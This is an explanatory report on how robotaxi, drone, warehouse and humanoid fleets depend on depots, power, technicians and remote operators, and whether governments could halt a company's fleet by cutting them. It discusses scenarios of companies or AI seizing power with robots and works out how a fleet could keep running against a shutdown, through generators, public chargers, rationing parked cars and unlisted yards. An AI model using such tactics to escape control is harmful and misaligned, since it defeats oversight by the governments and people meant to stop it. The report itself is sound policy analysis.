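# Dependence of autonomous robot fleets on depots, charging, maintenance and remote operators

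## What does an autonomous robot fleet depend on, and why does it matter who can cut it off?

An autonomous robot fleet is a group of robots that one operator dispatches and supports as a single system. Robotaxis, delivery drones and warehouse robots work in fleets, and humanoid robots are beginning to. No person sits at the controls, but each robot depends on supports, which are the things outside it that it needs to keep working. These include electricity, repairs, spare parts, servers, a data connection and sometimes a remote human who answers its questions. Most supports are at known addresses within some state's territory, so a government might be able to halt a company's fleet without confronting the robots.

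Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading robotaxi fleet in the United States. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. In California alone, its cars completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in September, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Enough is publicly known about Waymo's operations to follow one of its cars through a day.

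### One robotaxi's day

The car starts at a depot, a fixed site where robots park and charge and people clean, inspect and repair them. A rider requests a trip in an app. Before the car moves, the request travels over the mobile network to the company's servers, where dispatch software assigns the car and sends it the pickup point.

On the road, the automated driving system takes over. This onboard hardware and software drives the vehicle without a human and needs little outside support until it meets a situation it cannot resolve, such as a closed street with a worker waving cars through. It then sends a request to remote assistance, where a human answers a question or suggests a path while the system continues to do the driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents do not watch cars continuously and the driving system can reject their advice, which helps explain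 how about 70 agents on duty could serve 3,000 vehicles.

In remote driving, unlike remote advice, a distant human directly controls steering, speed or braking. Waymo states that its service does not rely on remote driving. Press coverage often does not distinguish between the two. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, lists "teleoperators" among the things Waymo needs for its expansion, and that word could refer to either job. If a car cannot safely continue, with or without advice, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which means a stopped state, ideally off the road.

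Some hours later the battery runs low or a passenger leaves a mess, and the dispatch software sends the empty car back to the depot. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, Hubbard reports, and those miles include trips to the depot.

At the depot, people service the cars. Business Insider's *Take a look inside Waymo's largest robotaxi depot* (2026) describes workers from the contractor Transdev and other outside firms plugging in chargers by hand and cleaning interiors. At least 40 of them were in the break room on the afternoon of the reporter's visit. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* gives a figure of roughly 70 workers per depot. The cars also need exterior cleaning, sensor calibration and condition checks, all of which Waymo's job advertisement *Machine Learning Engineer, Depot Automation* lists as depot work that the company wants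 to automate. Calibration means measuring exactly where each camera or laser scanner points, so that their readings place a pedestrian in the same spot. If something has broken, a technician needs a spare part to fix it before the car goes out again.

These dependencies persist as the business matures. In 2018, when the service had hundreds of riders in one metropolitan area, Waymo's *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix* already described relying on local teams for maintenance, fleet logistics and round-the-clock rider support. The company had just doubled its operations center in Chandler, Arizona, and expected this to let it run more cars. Depot space limited the fleet then and will probably do so again with 20,000 cars to house.

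| Support | What it does for the car | When the car needs it | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Charges the battery | Every shift or so | Grid connection and chargers, mostly at depots |
| Depot | Gives room to park, charge and work on the car | Every shift or so | Fixed sites in or near the service area |
| Technicians and cleaners | Plug in, clean, calibrate, repair | At most depot visits | At the depot |
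| Spare parts | Replace what wears out or breaks | Irregularly | Stores and factories, some of them abroad |
| Servers | Dispatch cars, check accounts, send software | Every trip | Data centers, possibly far away |
| Network | Carries messages between car, servers and staff | Throughout the trip | Masts and cables near the car |
| Remote operators | Answer questions, handle incidents | Now and then | Offices, some of them abroad |

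Other robots need the same things to different degrees. A warehouse robot never leaves the building that holds its charger, so whoever controls the building controls nearly everything it depends on. A delivery drone must return to a base after a short flight. Humanoids may rely more on remote operators than robotaxis do. Electrek (2025) describes Optimus, the humanoid Tesla is developing, as often remote-controlled.

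### A potential force, and a reply

Interest in what robot fleets depend on comes partly from some writers' worry that a company with a large robot workforce also has a potential military force. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute who studies how small groups could seize power with AI, described one scenario in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The company with the best AI expands into materials, energy, manufacturing and robotics, and the public welcomes this because the economy grows. The factories run without people, so no employees can notice a change of purpose or refuse to go along with it. Within a few months the company could switch production to weapons, and Davidson thinks that being known to have this ability might be enough for a power grab. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly claims that a company at the technological frontier could build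 an automated military from scratch very rapidly.

*Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026), by the think tank RethinkX, argues that a nation with millions of humanoid robots at work also has a military reserve of millions, because a humanoid can change jobs through a software update, without recruitment or training. It concedes that combat use would still require weapons, hardening and secure command. These are substantial requirements, and a software update alone would not make a warehouse robot fit for combat.

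On Tesla's earnings call in October 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, asked of the Optimus robots he hopes to build, "do I have at least a strong influence over that robot army?" According to Electrek, he feared that shareholders might oust him. He was talking about voting power inside a company, and reading the question as a threat to any government would go too far. But he did treat control of the robots as worth having apart from the money they earn.

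Autonomous robot fleets depend on support that a state can cut off. Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that a government can reassert control over AI firms by cutting them off from state-backed grids, "or simply threatening to", and that it can also use state-backed cloud services and access to chips as leverage. Their argument is about AI developers and their data centers. Applying it to robots goes a step further, but in one respect the step is easy, because a robotaxi depot has to be near its passengers, whereas a data center can serve a city from another continent.

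A similar reply comes up in debates about whether AI itself might seize power. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed all humans would lose the people who maintain the power grid and make its chips. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI observed that few if any robots can repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers. One reader responded that this would soon change, and suggested that governments consider banning such robots so that computers continue to need people. The exchange shows how much the reply depends on what robots cannot yet do.

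### The reply as an argument

Written out, the reply has five premises.

1. The fleet stops soon after someone cuts the support. Four questions test this, one for each group of supports: *How long can robots run without depots, chargers and grid power?*, *How quickly would a fleet wear out without technicians and spare parts?*, *What happens when a fleet loses its remote operators?* and *Can a fleet be stopped through its servers, networks or software?*
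2. The support lies within the state's reach. *How have governments stopped or restricted robot fleets so far?* tests this against actual cases.
3. The company cannot replace the support in time. *Would cutting these supports work against a company that resisted?* tests this for today's fleets. *How far can robots already charge, repair and build themselves?* and *What would self-maintaining robots change for state control?* test it for later ones.
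4. The state can bear the cost of cutting the support. This also belongs to *Would cutting these supports work against a company that resisted?*
5. The officials who must act are willing and able to. The record of past interventions bears on this, and so does the question about a company that resists.

If all five hold, the state can halt the fleet without fighting it. The section *How much control do these dependencies give a state?* evaluates that conclusion.

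The premises about stopping, reach and replacement must all be true of the same support. A fleet might stop within a day without chargers, but a government can't use that if the company can generate its own power. Spare parts might be irreplaceable, but cutting them off won't stop the fleet soon if it can run for a year without them. The argument therefore holds only if there is at least one chokepoint, meaning a support that many robots need, that is hard to replace quickly and that someone else can cut off.

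Let the running time T be how long the fleet keeps working after the cut, and let R be the time the company needs to replace what it lost. The fleet stops only if T is shorter than R, and it then stands still for R − T. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the cars can run for one day without their chargers and the company needs 30 days to set up new ones. The fleet then stands still for 29 days. If the cars can run for 60 days without their usual technicians and the company hires others in 30, the fleet doesn't stop. In practice robots drop out one by one, so T also depends on how many idle robots count as a stopped fleet.

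Officials also need time to notice a danger and act on it. If this takes D days, the fleet keeps working for D + T days after the danger begins. The essay *Can’t we just unplug it?* argues that when an AI gains power fast enough, even people with full access to the off switch react too late. D might be only hours for a robotaxi company that misbehaves in public, but it might be longer than the whole episode for Davidson's secretive factory.

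Of the things a robot fleet depends on, electricity may be one of the easier to replace. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay broadly in favor of using energy as a lever, acknowledges that electricity can come from many places, including private generators and microgrids off the public grid. Technicians are harder to replace for now. Self-maintenance, in which robots charge, clean, diagnose and repair robots without human help, would change that. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes the extreme case, self-sufficient AI, which would have its own mines, factories and power plants and would keep growing if every human died. Engineers use the term closure for the share of what a system needs to maintain and reproduce itself that it makes itself. A Waymo depot is very far from the full closure Cotra describes.

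Some governments have more power than others to cut off what a fleet depends on. Understanding AI's *Waymo's investments in San Francisco may be paying off* explains that San Francisco's officials have little to no authority over Waymo's operations there, because California regulates the technology at state level. The city has almost no legal control over the depots, even though they are a short drive from city hall. Some support is spread across countries, so no single government controls all of it. Waymo bases part of its remote assistance abroad, although the team that deals with collisions and emergency crews works only in the United States.

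The more useful a fleet is, the more harm it does to cut it off. Halting 51,000 robotaxi rides a day would inconvenience many Californians, but they could still take a bus or a taxi with a driver. Halting robots that stock shops and staff hospitals would be more serious. Singh and Reuel describe how firms already benefit from this dependence, since a company can deter strict oversight through its economic importance or by threatening to relocate.

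The officials are the last part of the argument, and may be its weakest. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine robotics companies that mine and manufacture for themselves while legislatures split along party lines over whether to restrain them. Many employees become more loyal to the company than to the country. One government finally acts after a company attacks drone facilities abroad without permission. It sends law enforcement first, and turns to military force after tracing a covert cyberattack on itself to the company. The scenario is fictional, offered as a possibility to avoid, but the government's hesitation is easy to believe. As Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a company can describe its machines as ordinary general-purpose robots, and a president who hopes to gain from the company may choose not to enforce the law.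 Officials may also see how powerful a system has become and still feel no urge to switch it off until it is too late, as *Can't we just unplug it?* points out.

### Stopping, seizing and using

Talk of a state "taking control" of a fleet runs together three acts that need different means.

Withholding one chokepoint is enough to stop a fleet's robots from working, and nobody has to touch them. The state might close the depots or order a utility to disconnect the chargers. It might also use remote disabling, which means stopping a machine over a network by sending a command or withholding an authorization.

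Seizing the sites means taking physical possession of depots, chargers, stores and any robots there, which requires people on site. It usually also stops the fleet, but after a delay, because cars on the road keep going until they need the depot. The company can still send those cars instructions as long as it holds its servers.

Gaining use of the robots means getting them to do what the state wants, which takes more than possession. A government holding 200 parked robotaxis needs the driving software, the dispatch system and the credentials to send one across town. The credentials are the passwords and cryptographic keys by which a robot's software recognizes a valid command. The government probably also needs some of the engineers. It could wipe the machines and install its own software if it had software that could drive them.

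In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson considers a head of state who installs software loyal to himself in the army's robots. He argues that no rival could simply load a different AI onto them, because the government controls that infrastructure. Whoever chooses the robots' software decides whom they obey, and in a private fleet the company makes that choice. But Davidson doubts that such control would be simple to keep across a large force, which would probably have hundreds of different AI systems running different equipment, with military contractors checking the designs.

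Rules made in advance could change who holds some of these powers. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organization RAND, focuses more on hijackers than on owners. It warns that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. Its possible policies include allowing software updates only at authorized wired charging stations, giving authorized human controllers an exclusive encrypted channel, and fitting robots with receivers that can trigger a safe shutdown. If the state controlled the shutdown receivers, it could stop a fleet but not direct it. The encrypted channel comes closer to letting the state use the fleet, since the paper envisages humans directing robots away from hazards much as air traffic controllers direct pilots. The charging-station rule would make depots much more valuable to seize,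 because robots would depend on them for new software as well as power.

Someone who fears a company's robots only needs a way to stop them. But if a government has come to rely on those robots for deliveries or repairs, and can stop the fleet but not use it, it loses that work for as long as the fleet is stopped.

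## How long can robots run without depots, chargers and grid power?

A Waymo robotaxi with a full battery can do a little less than a normal day's work before it needs a charger. If all the depots in a city lost power at once, half the robotaxis there would probably stop within about 11 hours and nearly all within a day. Waymo would then look for electricity elsewhere, and would have more options than the small number of depots suggests.

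### What a depot consists of

In spring 2024, a reporter for Understanding AI visited Waymo's depot at 201 Toland Street in southeastern San Francisco. The depot held dozens of cars and had 19 charging stations, each able to charge two cars. A car that needed power drove itself to a free station and showed a "low battery" icon on its roof, and a technician plugged it in.

Depots can hold many more cars than they can charge at once. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 200 cars at one depot at 2:30 p.m. Roughly half were Jaguar I-PACEs and half were Ojais, the newer vans that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for Waymo. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg figures of over 1,200 Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco region, so the depot held about a sixth of the regional fleet. Los Angeles has over 900 vehicles, Phoenix has over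 500, and San Antonio and Denver have a few dozen each.

A robotaxi company needs four to six charging and service sites in a mid-sized market, according to Ming Maa, who runs the fleet manager Moove AV, in Axios' *What's next in robotaxis* (2026). The article puts the power demand of one depot at 4 to 12 megawatts (MW). Twelve megawatts would supply 80 fast chargers at 150 kilowatts each. Few urban plots have both the right zoning and a grid connection of that size. In Axios' *Robotaxi infrastructure draws investor rush* (2026), the head of the charging company Voltera says each market offers only "a handful of sites". Building the infrastructure for a new city can take three years or more.

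Robotaxi companies often own little of this infrastructure. Voltera buys the land, arranges the grid connection, and procures and operates the chargers, according to *Policy environment will have an effect on how fast we invest* (Jayanthan, 2024). Its competitor Terawatt owns both the real estate and the charging equipment at its sites (Terawatt Infrastructure, 2026). EVwire lists Waymo among Terawatt's most prolific clients and puts Terawatt's holdings at more than 50 properties, many still under development. One of its finished depots, near Los Angeles International Airport, has 29 fast chargers behind a guarded gate, according to *LAXREV*, a report to the California Energy Commission (Hosmer and Dougherty, 2026). Terawatt built it for ride-hail drivers, and it may or may not also serve robotaxis.

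Another company may do a fleet's daily work. The car rental group Avis handles charging infrastructure, maintenance and general depot operations for Waymo in Dallas, as Waymo (2025) announced. Moove manages Waymo's fleet in Phoenix. In Nashville, a subsidiary of the ride-hail company Lyft started building an 80,000-square-foot depot for Waymo's cars in 2026. Tesla prefers to own its sites. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla has applied to build charging stations only for its robotaxis in Mesa and Chandler, Arizona, including 56 stalls at the Chandler site.

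A government that wanted to shut off the chargers could therefore go to a landlord, a charging company or a utility, each of which would have less reason to resist than the robotaxi company. The utility may be the easiest to approach. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo describes buying renewable electricity from local utilities and from community choice programs, public bodies that buy power for residents. Those programs choose the supplier, but the utility still delivers the electricity over its wires.

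Closing one depot would achieve much less, because other depots in the region could charge some of its cars overnight, when fewer people want rides, and the infrastructure companies may have spare stalls nearby. To stop a city's fleet, officials would have to cut off four to six sites at about the same time.

### The energy sum

In February 2026 Waymo reported that its 3,000 vehicles drove over four million miles a week. That is about 190 miles per vehicle per day:

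4,000,000 miles ÷ 3,000 vehicles ÷ 7 days ≈ 190 miles

Some vehicles are always in the workshop, so the ones in service probably drive rather more.

Most of the cars in the fleet were then I-PACEs. The US Environmental Protection Agency rates this model at 234 miles of range and 44 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per 100 miles, measured at the plug. At that rate, driving 190 miles takes 84 kWh from the grid. Charging wastes a little under a fifth of this, so the car draws about 69 kWh from its battery, which can deliver about 85 kWh. A car would therefore use about four fifths of its battery each day.

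The agency rates an ordinary car with a human driver, though, and a robotaxi also has to power its sensors and computers. Companies rarely publish how much power these draw. If the car averages 15 miles per hour, it would be on the road for about 13 hours a day. If the sensors, computers and air conditioning together draw 2 kilowatts, they would add 25 kWh and raise the day's total to about 94 kWh, which is more than a full battery holds. A full charge would then last for about 170 miles, or about 22 hours including time off the road.

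The same assumptions give the demand of whole fleets, measured at the plug.

| Fleet | Driving alone, per day | With sensors, computers and air conditioning | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | 84 kWh | 115 kWh | 5 kW |
| 3,000 (February 2026) | 250 MWh | 345 MWh | 14 MW |
| 4,000 (October 2026) | 335 MWh | 460 MWh | 19 MW |
| 20,000 (planned) | 1,680 MWh | 2,300 MWh | 96 MW |

Ojais may use more or less energy than I-PACEs, and Waymo has not disclosed the Ojai's range, so the later rows are rougher than the earlier ones. The fleet will also change fast, as Stumpf reports that Waymo wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026.

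The fleet's average electricity demand is modest, and two of the largest depots together have enough grid capacity to supply all 4,000 vehicles at that level. Depots need larger connections than average demand would require because many cars return at the same time. Companies also need several depots to shorten trips to chargers, since cars make those trips without passengers.

Cars will have different charge levels when the power goes off. Suppose these levels are spread evenly between 20 and 100 percent, and each car stops working at 10 percent so it can still reach a parking space. The emptiest cars then stop after about 2 hours, half the fleet has stopped after about 11, and the last cars stop after about 20. These times assume an average pace. The fleet would last longer after a cut at midnight than after one just before the evening rush, because the cars would drive little for the first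 few hours.

### Idling, parking and rationing

A stationary car with its computers on uses much less energy than a moving one. If it draws 2 kilowatts, a full battery lasts about 42 hours and one that is a fifth full lasts about 8. If the car parks and switches off its driving system, it might keep most of its charge for weeks.

A company that expected a power cut could keep part of its fleet running longer by parking the rest. Four thousand fully charged cars hold about 340 MWh, slightly less than the fleet uses in a day. If the company parked nine cars in ten and brought each one out only when another ran flat, it could keep 400 cars working for about nine days. A taxi business would gain little from this, because it would lose nine tenths of its rides. The extra days would be worth more to a company that needed its robots for a few important jobs. Someone planning to halt such a fleet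 should therefore count the energy in the parked cars as well as in those on the road, and might do better to act without warning, before the company can fully charge every car.

### The gridlock of July 4, 2026

Stranded robotaxis can run out of charge before they reach a charger, as some Waymos did in San Francisco. More than 100,000 people came to the north of the city for a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the event's only parking area and blocked it for hours. Another line of Waymos stood on Edie Road, a connecting road in the Presidio, the park at the southern end of the bridge. Crews had to tow away the cars that ran out of charge while idling.

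Waymo confirmed that some of its cars had run out of charge but declined to say how many, and in its statement it referred only to "several" disrupted vehicles. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens stranded, and one witness told the station he had seen about 20. These counts cover all the stuck cars, including many that drove off by themselves once the road cleared.

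Accounts of the cause also differ. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) blames the dead batteries for the gridlock. Waymo told reporters that the crowds, congestion and some unplanned road closures came first, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Figures from Uber, a competitor, give Waymo's account some support. At 9 pm, 66 percent of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or slower, according to an Uber email described in Barmann's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026). But Uber sent that email to accuse Waymo of obstructing key roads, and Waymo's cars may have caused some of the slow traffic. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that Waymo's cars had been struggling with the crowds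 before the fireworks began. His letter, quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), describes cars immobilized in travel lanes and city shuttle buses trapped behind them. The jam probably trapped Waymo's cars, which then made it worse, and the cars that ran out of charge prolonged it.

Idling for a few hours shouldn't empty a battery. At 2 kilowatts, a car standing still for three hours would use 6 kWh, or 7 percent of a full charge. So the cars that lost power had probably arrived with little charge left after a busy day, or they draw much more than 2 kilowatts when they creep forward in a crowd. If they arrived low on charge, the company could avoid a repeat by calling cars in earlier on such evenings, though it would then provide fewer rides.

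Waymo's staff and the local authorities took several hours to clear the cars, BGR reports. Many people nearby had lost phone service, which may have kept some cars from getting remote advice. Waymo promised to "apply any learnings" to its operations and pointed to other large events it had served without trouble, including World Cup games. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars only one part of a "stew of bad things", but pressed state regulators to consider keeping Waymos off the streets during major events. Lurie asked the state to make companies prove they can cope with large crowds before they deploy.

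A government that cut off a fleet's power would face the same problem on a larger scale, because an electric car with a flat battery needs a tow truck or a mobile charger. If the cars had a few hours' warning and somewhere to go, most would park before their batteries ran out. If police had also locked the depots, about 1,200 cars around San Francisco would have to park on the street. The nearest precedent is the blackout of December 2025, when over 1,500 Waymos stalled for reasons that had little to do with their batteries and people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

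### Drones, humanoids, trucks and other robots

Other robots run for anywhere from minutes to most of a day. The figures below for electric robots are rounded from makers' advertised running times for models on sale up to 2025. Newer models may run longer, and heavy loads or cold weather shorten the times.

| Robot | Running time on a full charge or tank | Usual place to refuel | Can it refuel away from company sites? |
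|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drone | Under an hour of flight | Pad or dock at its base | Rarely; it needs a landing place and a charger made for it |
| Pavement delivery robot | Several hours to a working day | Local hub, often with staff | Yes, if someone brings the charger or a fresh battery |
| Warehouse robot | Roughly a shift, sometimes more | Charging docks on the warehouse floor | No; it works only in its own building |
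| Humanoid | 2 to 5 hours | Dock or exchangeable battery | Yes; an ordinary wall socket can supply its charger |
| Robotaxi | About 20 hours of normal service | Depot | Yes, if a person plugs it in |
| Driverless diesel truck | About 20 hours of nonstop highway driving | Company terminal or truck stop | Yes, if a person works the pump |

Delivery drones are the easiest robots to stop. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, designed its standard aircraft to fly about 6 miles out and 6 miles back at around 65 miles per hour, so a full trip takes about 11 minutes plus the time for the drop. Closing the base therefore ends deliveries from it almost at once. Warehouse robots run for longer but are confined to their building. If the utility cuts the building's power, they stop within a shift or so. The lights, conveyor belts and doors also lose power, which would probably stop the work before the robots'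 batteries ran down.

Pavement robots carry small batteries, so a worker with a van could collect them and charge them in a garage. If a company lost its hub, it would need a new one nearby because the robots' short range keeps them in one neighborhood, but any room with enough sockets could serve as the hub.

Humanoids have the shortest running time of the ground robots, but they may be the hardest to deprive of power. The newest model from the American company Figure has a 2.3 kWh battery that lasts about five hours. Working around the clock, it would use about 11 kWh a day, before charging losses. One American household circuit can supply about 35 kWh a day, enough for three of these robots. A robotaxi would need more than three such circuits. Cutting power to a factory would stop the humanoids working there, as long as they stayed. If their owner could truck them to an apartment block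 or a warehouse across town, officials would have to find them before cutting off their power again.

A driverless truck can run for a long time because diesel stores so much energy. A truck that carries 200 gallons and gets 6.5 miles per gallon can drive 1,300 miles, which takes almost 22 hours at 60 miles per hour. A human driver would have to stop and rest long before the tank was empty. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told a US senator that Aurora, an American company with driverless trucks on the road, already staffs its remote assistance day and night. A driverless truck may cross state borders several times before it needs fuel, but it can't fill its own tank. Truck stops are common along highways and serve anyone who pays, so a state that wanted to cut off a diesel fleet's fuel would have to get thousands of stations to refuse it, or else stop the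 trucks on the road.

### What could replace a depot's chargers?

A company that loses the use of its depots might turn to public chargers, mobile chargers, its own generators and batteries, or rented land. How much each helps depends on how the government shut the depots down. If a utility disconnects them, the company still has the sites but needs another source of electricity. If police close them, it needs new places to charge and can't use any generators locked inside.

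Public chargers would be the quickest replacement for depot chargers. The 1,200 cars around San Francisco need about 138 MWh a day at the plug. If a fast charger delivers 75 kW on average, each car needs about an hour and a half of charging a day, and the fleet would need about 80 chargers running around the clock, or 160 running half the time. The Bay Area has well over a thousand public fast chargers.

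The cars can't plug themselves in at these chargers, so the company would have to send attendants. Twenty people on eight-hour shifts could serve all 1,200 cars at a few large stations, assuming each car charges between one and two times a day and each charge takes five minutes of an attendant's time, including the walk and the unplugging. If the cars were spread over dozens of small stations, the work might take several times as many people. The company could probably arrange this within days using its existing depot staff, and the fleet could then run for as long as the charging networks accepted its payments. Robotic charging would remove the need for attendants, but Waymo had not introduced it commercially by mid-2026.

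A government could close this route by ordering the networks to refuse the company's accounts, which is simpler than guarding every charger. The networks could probably comply quickly, since most public chargers check the customer's account before releasing power. Tesla would be harder to cut off because it owns about 7,000 public charging locations worldwide, according to Electrek, and its robotaxis could fall back on those. A government would have to either shut those chargers off for ordinary drivers too or find a way to block only the robotaxis.

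Mobile chargers, which are vans or trailers with a large battery, can rescue stranded cars but can't keep a fleet running. A van with 200 kWh on board can power two robotaxis for not quite a day each, and then it has to recharge. Supplying the San Francisco region's robotaxis this way would take about 700 vanloads a day. A van could help many more cars if it gave each one only the few kWh needed to reach a parking space.

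Diesel generators are a much more serious substitute. A depot that serves 200 cars uses about 23 MWh a day, an average of just under 1 megawatt, and a generator of that size fits into a shipping container. It would burn about 1,600 gallons a day, so a 9,000-gallon road tanker would keep it running for more than five days. All 1,200 cars in the region would need slightly more than one tanker a day. Companies rent out such generators for construction sites and emergencies, so a fleet operator might get a few within days, but would perhaps need weeks to get enough to replace every depot's grid connection. The fleet would then depend on diesel deliveries, which officials could stop. Officials could also refuse the air-quality permits that large generators usually need, but a company that had already decided to defy the government would probably ignore that requirement.

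Stationary batteries can power a depot for hours, or for a day or two. A 200-car depot uses 23 MWh a day, so it would need six large container batteries, which hold about 4 MWh each, to get through one day without the grid. Solar panels could recharge them in principle, but producing 23 MWh a day takes about 25 acres of panels even in California, and urban depots don't have that much land.

Waymo has a growing supply of old car batteries. Its *A second life for EV batteries, clean energy for communities* (June 2026) announced that B2U would turn them into storage for the electricity grids of Texas and California. This doesn't protect the depots from power outages, because the batteries feed the public grid and B2U runs the installations. Waymo could keep some at its depots instead. If each retired pack still held 60 kWh, a 200-car depot would need nearly 400 of them to run for one day.

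Rented lots can provide enough space. Two hundred cars fit on an acre or two, and an owner might hand over a half-empty parking lot within days. Without chargers, though, a lot extends the cars' running time only by letting them switch off to save energy, and getting a grid connection could take years. Local politics can also get in the way, as when neighbors objected to Waymo's charging lots in Santa Monica. According to Understanding AI, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors unanimously refused to let Waymo turn the warehouse next to its Toland Street depot into offices and staff parking, partly because the supervisors resented having so little power over the company.

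Lots are more useful with generators. A towable 100-kilowatt generator with a fast charger can supply about 20 robotaxis a day from any yard that a fuel truck can reach, so 60 generators could keep the San Francisco fleet running from sites that aren't on any list of depots. Assembling that many would probably take weeks, or less if the company had bought them in advance. The yards would be hard to keep secret, because robotaxis are easy to recognize and police could find each yard by following a car that was low on charge.

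| Substitute | Time to set up | What it adds | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chargers | Days | Continued service while the networks cooperate | Attendants and accepted payments |
| Battery vans | Days | Up to a day per car, for a few cars | Somewhere to recharge |
| Diesel generators | Days to weeks | Continued service while fuel arrives | Tanker deliveries and a site |
| Stationary batteries | Weeks or more, unless already on site | Hours to a day or two | Something to refill them |
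| Rented lots | Days | Parking only | Power from elsewhere |

The setup times are rough estimates for a company with money and no legal obstacles. Given those times and a running time of less than a day, a fleet whose depots all closed without warning would probably stop or shrink for some days and then partly recover, unless the government also restricted access to public chargers and fuel. A company that had already stored generators and diesel might hardly stop.

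## How quickly would a fleet wear out without technicians and spare parts?

Even with plenty of electricity, Waymo's cars would stop within about a day if everyone at its depots went home and nobody replaced them, because the cars can't plug themselves in. The company could replace that labor quickly. Skilled technicians are harder to replace, but the fleet could probably run without them for some weeks, and without new spare parts for months.

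### The manual work

In August 2026, an anonymous "robotaxi handler" employed by Transdev at one of Waymo's San Francisco depots described the job to Reist (2026) in *Cleaning Up Poop*. Handlers park and charge the cars, fix technical issues and send dirty or damaged cars to other staff, according to Jalopnik. They also copy the data that the cars record on rides into storage, as The A.V. Club's *Read This* recounts. A car could probably keep driving if nobody copied its data, but Waymo's engineers would lose the recordings.

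Technicians do the more skilled work. Waymo compared their regular checks of the self-driving hardware to preflight checks on an aircraft. In *The road to affordable autonomous mobility*, the consulting firm McKinsey expects such checks, sensor recalibration and error tracing to be expensive in the technology's first years. Tracing an error can take a long time because a loose cable, a failing sensor and a software bug may all produce the same symptom.

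Some work has to happen on the street. According to Jacobs's *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20*, a Waymo won't drive if its sensors register a door as only partly latched, so the company pays people through a towing app called Honk to shut it. The job pays up to $24, according to Gioino's *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (2026). Motional, another robotaxi developer, told a US senator that it may send field staff when it can't resolve a problem remotely.

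Waymo doesn't publish a service schedule, so the frequencies below are estimates. The tire and brake estimates are based on typical intervals for electric cars and a robotaxi that drives 190 miles a day.

| Work | How often per car | Who can do it | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in | Once or twice a day | Almost anyone | The car stops within a day |
| Cleaning the cabin | At most depot visits | Almost anyone | The car still drives, but riders avoid it |
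| Cleaning sensors | Daily or so, more in bad weather | Almost anyone | The car sees less and may refuse to drive |
| Calibrating sensors | After a knock or a replacement, and when checks show drift | Trained technician | The car misjudges positions or refuses to drive |
| Rotating tires | Every 4 to 6 weeks | Any mechanic | Tires wear unevenly |
| Replacing tires | Every 4 to 7 months | Any mechanic | Punctures and longer stopping distances |
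| Replacing brake pads | Every year or more | Any mechanic | Weaker brakes |
| Diagnosing faults | Irregularly | Trained technician | The car stays parked |
| Repairing collision damage | Irregularly | Body shop, then a technician to recalibrate | The car stays parked if the damage is serious |
| Recovery and towing | Irregularly | Tow truck driver | The car may block a lane |

### How many people it takes

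If a depot serves 200 cars, Jalopnik's figure of 70 workers per depot means about one worker for every three cars. Seventy full-time workers supply about 2,800 hours a week, or two hours of labor per car per day. At that ratio, the fleet of 4,000 cars needs about 1,400 depot workers, and a fleet of 20,000 would need 7,000. These numbers are rough, because depots differ in size and some of the 70 may work part-time. But they fit Waymo's (2026) statement that it and its partners create "thousands of roles", a total that also covers jobs outside the depots.

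Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, gives a much lower estimate. It expects companies to need about 190 workers to build and service every 1,000 autonomous vehicles they deploy each year, according to *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs* (Burleigh, 2026). The group applies that ratio to yearly production. Its forecast of 114,000 jobs for 9 million vehicles works out to only about 13 workers per 1,000 vehicles on the road, compared with about 350 per 1,000 at Waymo's depots today. The forecast is much too low unless depots become far more efficient.

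Contractors such as Transdev and Avis do most of this work. Another contractor, Avomo, handles maintenance, charging and cleaning in Austin and Atlanta, according to the newsletter AV Fleet Tech. A government could therefore remove the workers from several depots with one order to one contractor, if the contractor obeyed. Waymo could then offer the work to another contractor or hire the same people itself.

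Handlers would be easy to replace. Jalopnik reports that they get a week of training after orientation, earn $29 an hour and often learn which depot they will work at only two hours before a shift. Some former Lyft drivers already clean and service Waymo's cars (Landymore, 2026, *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*). In a large city, a company offering good pay could probably find a few hundred handlers within two weeks.

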